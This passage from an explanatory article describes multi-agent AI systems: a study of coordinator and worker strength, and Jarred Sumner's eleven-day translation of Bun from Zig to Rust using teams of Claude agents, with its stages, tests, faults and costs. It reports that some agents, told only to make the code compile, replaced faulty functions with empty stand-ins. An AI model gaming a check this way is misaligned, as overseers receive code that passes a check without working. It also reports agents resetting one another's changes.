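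In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the workers' ability mattered more than the coordinator's. On web research, centralised teams with strong workers and a weak coordinator beat those with weak workers and a strong coordinator, for all three companies' models. With Anthropic's models, strong workers under a weak coordinator also beat a team made up entirely of strong models, by 42 to 32 percent. This is weak evidence about problems that nobody knows how to divide, because dividing the work may not be the hardest part of web research, where separate lines of search are fairly easy to name.

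### Half a million lines in eleven days

The largest well-documented project of this kind was the translation of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used teams of Claude agents to translate it in May 2026. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives the size of the original as 535,496 lines, not counting comments. The translation took 11 days and about 50 workflows, each a loop in which agents wrote, reviewed and corrected code.

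The work went through several stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to turning Zig patterns into Rust. Agents also made a table of how long each item of data has to stay in memory.
2. He tried the method on three files, then ran it on all 1,448.
3. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections.
4. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors. A workflow grouped them by component and shared them among up to 64 agents.
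5. Agents worked through the failing tests until every test passed on six combinations of operating system and processor.

The reviewing agents saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code scheduled a connection for a library to close later but freed the connection's memory immediately. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it a second time. The code compiled cleanly, but a reviewer caught the fault.

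Automatic tests replaced much of the human review that a million new lines of code would otherwise have required. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they could run unchanged on both the old and new versions. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called this a crucial factor, because the tests could then be used to check that the new program behaved like the old one. The tests made nearly 1.4 million separate checks on one system.

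The tests also supplied the subtasks. A failing test gives an agent an error message to investigate without knowing what the other 63 are doing. Once the test passes, the agents have some assurance that the repair works with the rest of the program, much as Lean let mathematicians accept proofs from strangers. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

When Sumner asked the agents to make all the code compile, a weaker check than passing tests, some replaced the faulty functions with empty stand-ins. These compile but fail any test of what the functions are supposed to do. Sumner then told reviewers to reject code that needed a long comment to excuse it.

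The translation passed every test, but Sumner lists 19 known faults that it introduced, all since repaired. One arose because Zig's `assert` runs the code inside it in every version of a program, while Rust's similar-looking `debug_assert!` drops that code from the version users receive. The program therefore worked in developers' test versions but skipped a step in the released one. Another arose because an agent left in a temporary number that cut the limit on stored filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the lower limit.

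The agents also had trouble sharing files. Two minutes into the first full run, they began undoing one another's work with commands that set aside or reset everybody's changes. A separate copy of the project for each agent would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents among four copies.

The model use before the translation went live would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. Sixty-four agents working for 11 days amount to at most 704 agent-days, so one agent at the same speed might have needed up to two years. The team clearly saved time, but Sumner didn't try the job with a single agent, so nobody knows whether one would have made more or fewer mistakes.

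Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and used an unreleased Anthropic model for much of the work. Willison found evidence that his own copy of Claude Code was running the new version, which supports the claim that people were already using it. The project is still a favourable case because the agents, as with MAKER's million moves, did not have to discover what to do. They could take the list of parts and the correct behaviour of each from the old program.

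### Different limits, different checks

These systems divide work on a much larger scale than Ought's volunteers did, but their agents also see far more information. Anthropic's lead agent could hold 200,000 tokens, or about 150,000 words, while Ought favoured limits of around 70 words. Sumner's agents shared a guide, a table and the program. An agent with an unclear instruction could often look for the missing information, so these projects don't test whether self-contained subtasks are enough.

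People also supervised the work differently. Sumner read much of the code and watched the workflows for most of the 11 days. When he found a recurring mistake, he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. He did not approve each step, and could not have done so at the peak rate of 1,300 lines a minute. In Ought's terms, this was largely supervision of outcomes, measured by tests.

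The reviewers who saw only the changed code came closest to factored evaluation. This restriction kept them from adopting the writer's assumptions. But the reviewers were also models, and Sumner relied on reading samples of their work to judge whether they were catching the mistakes.
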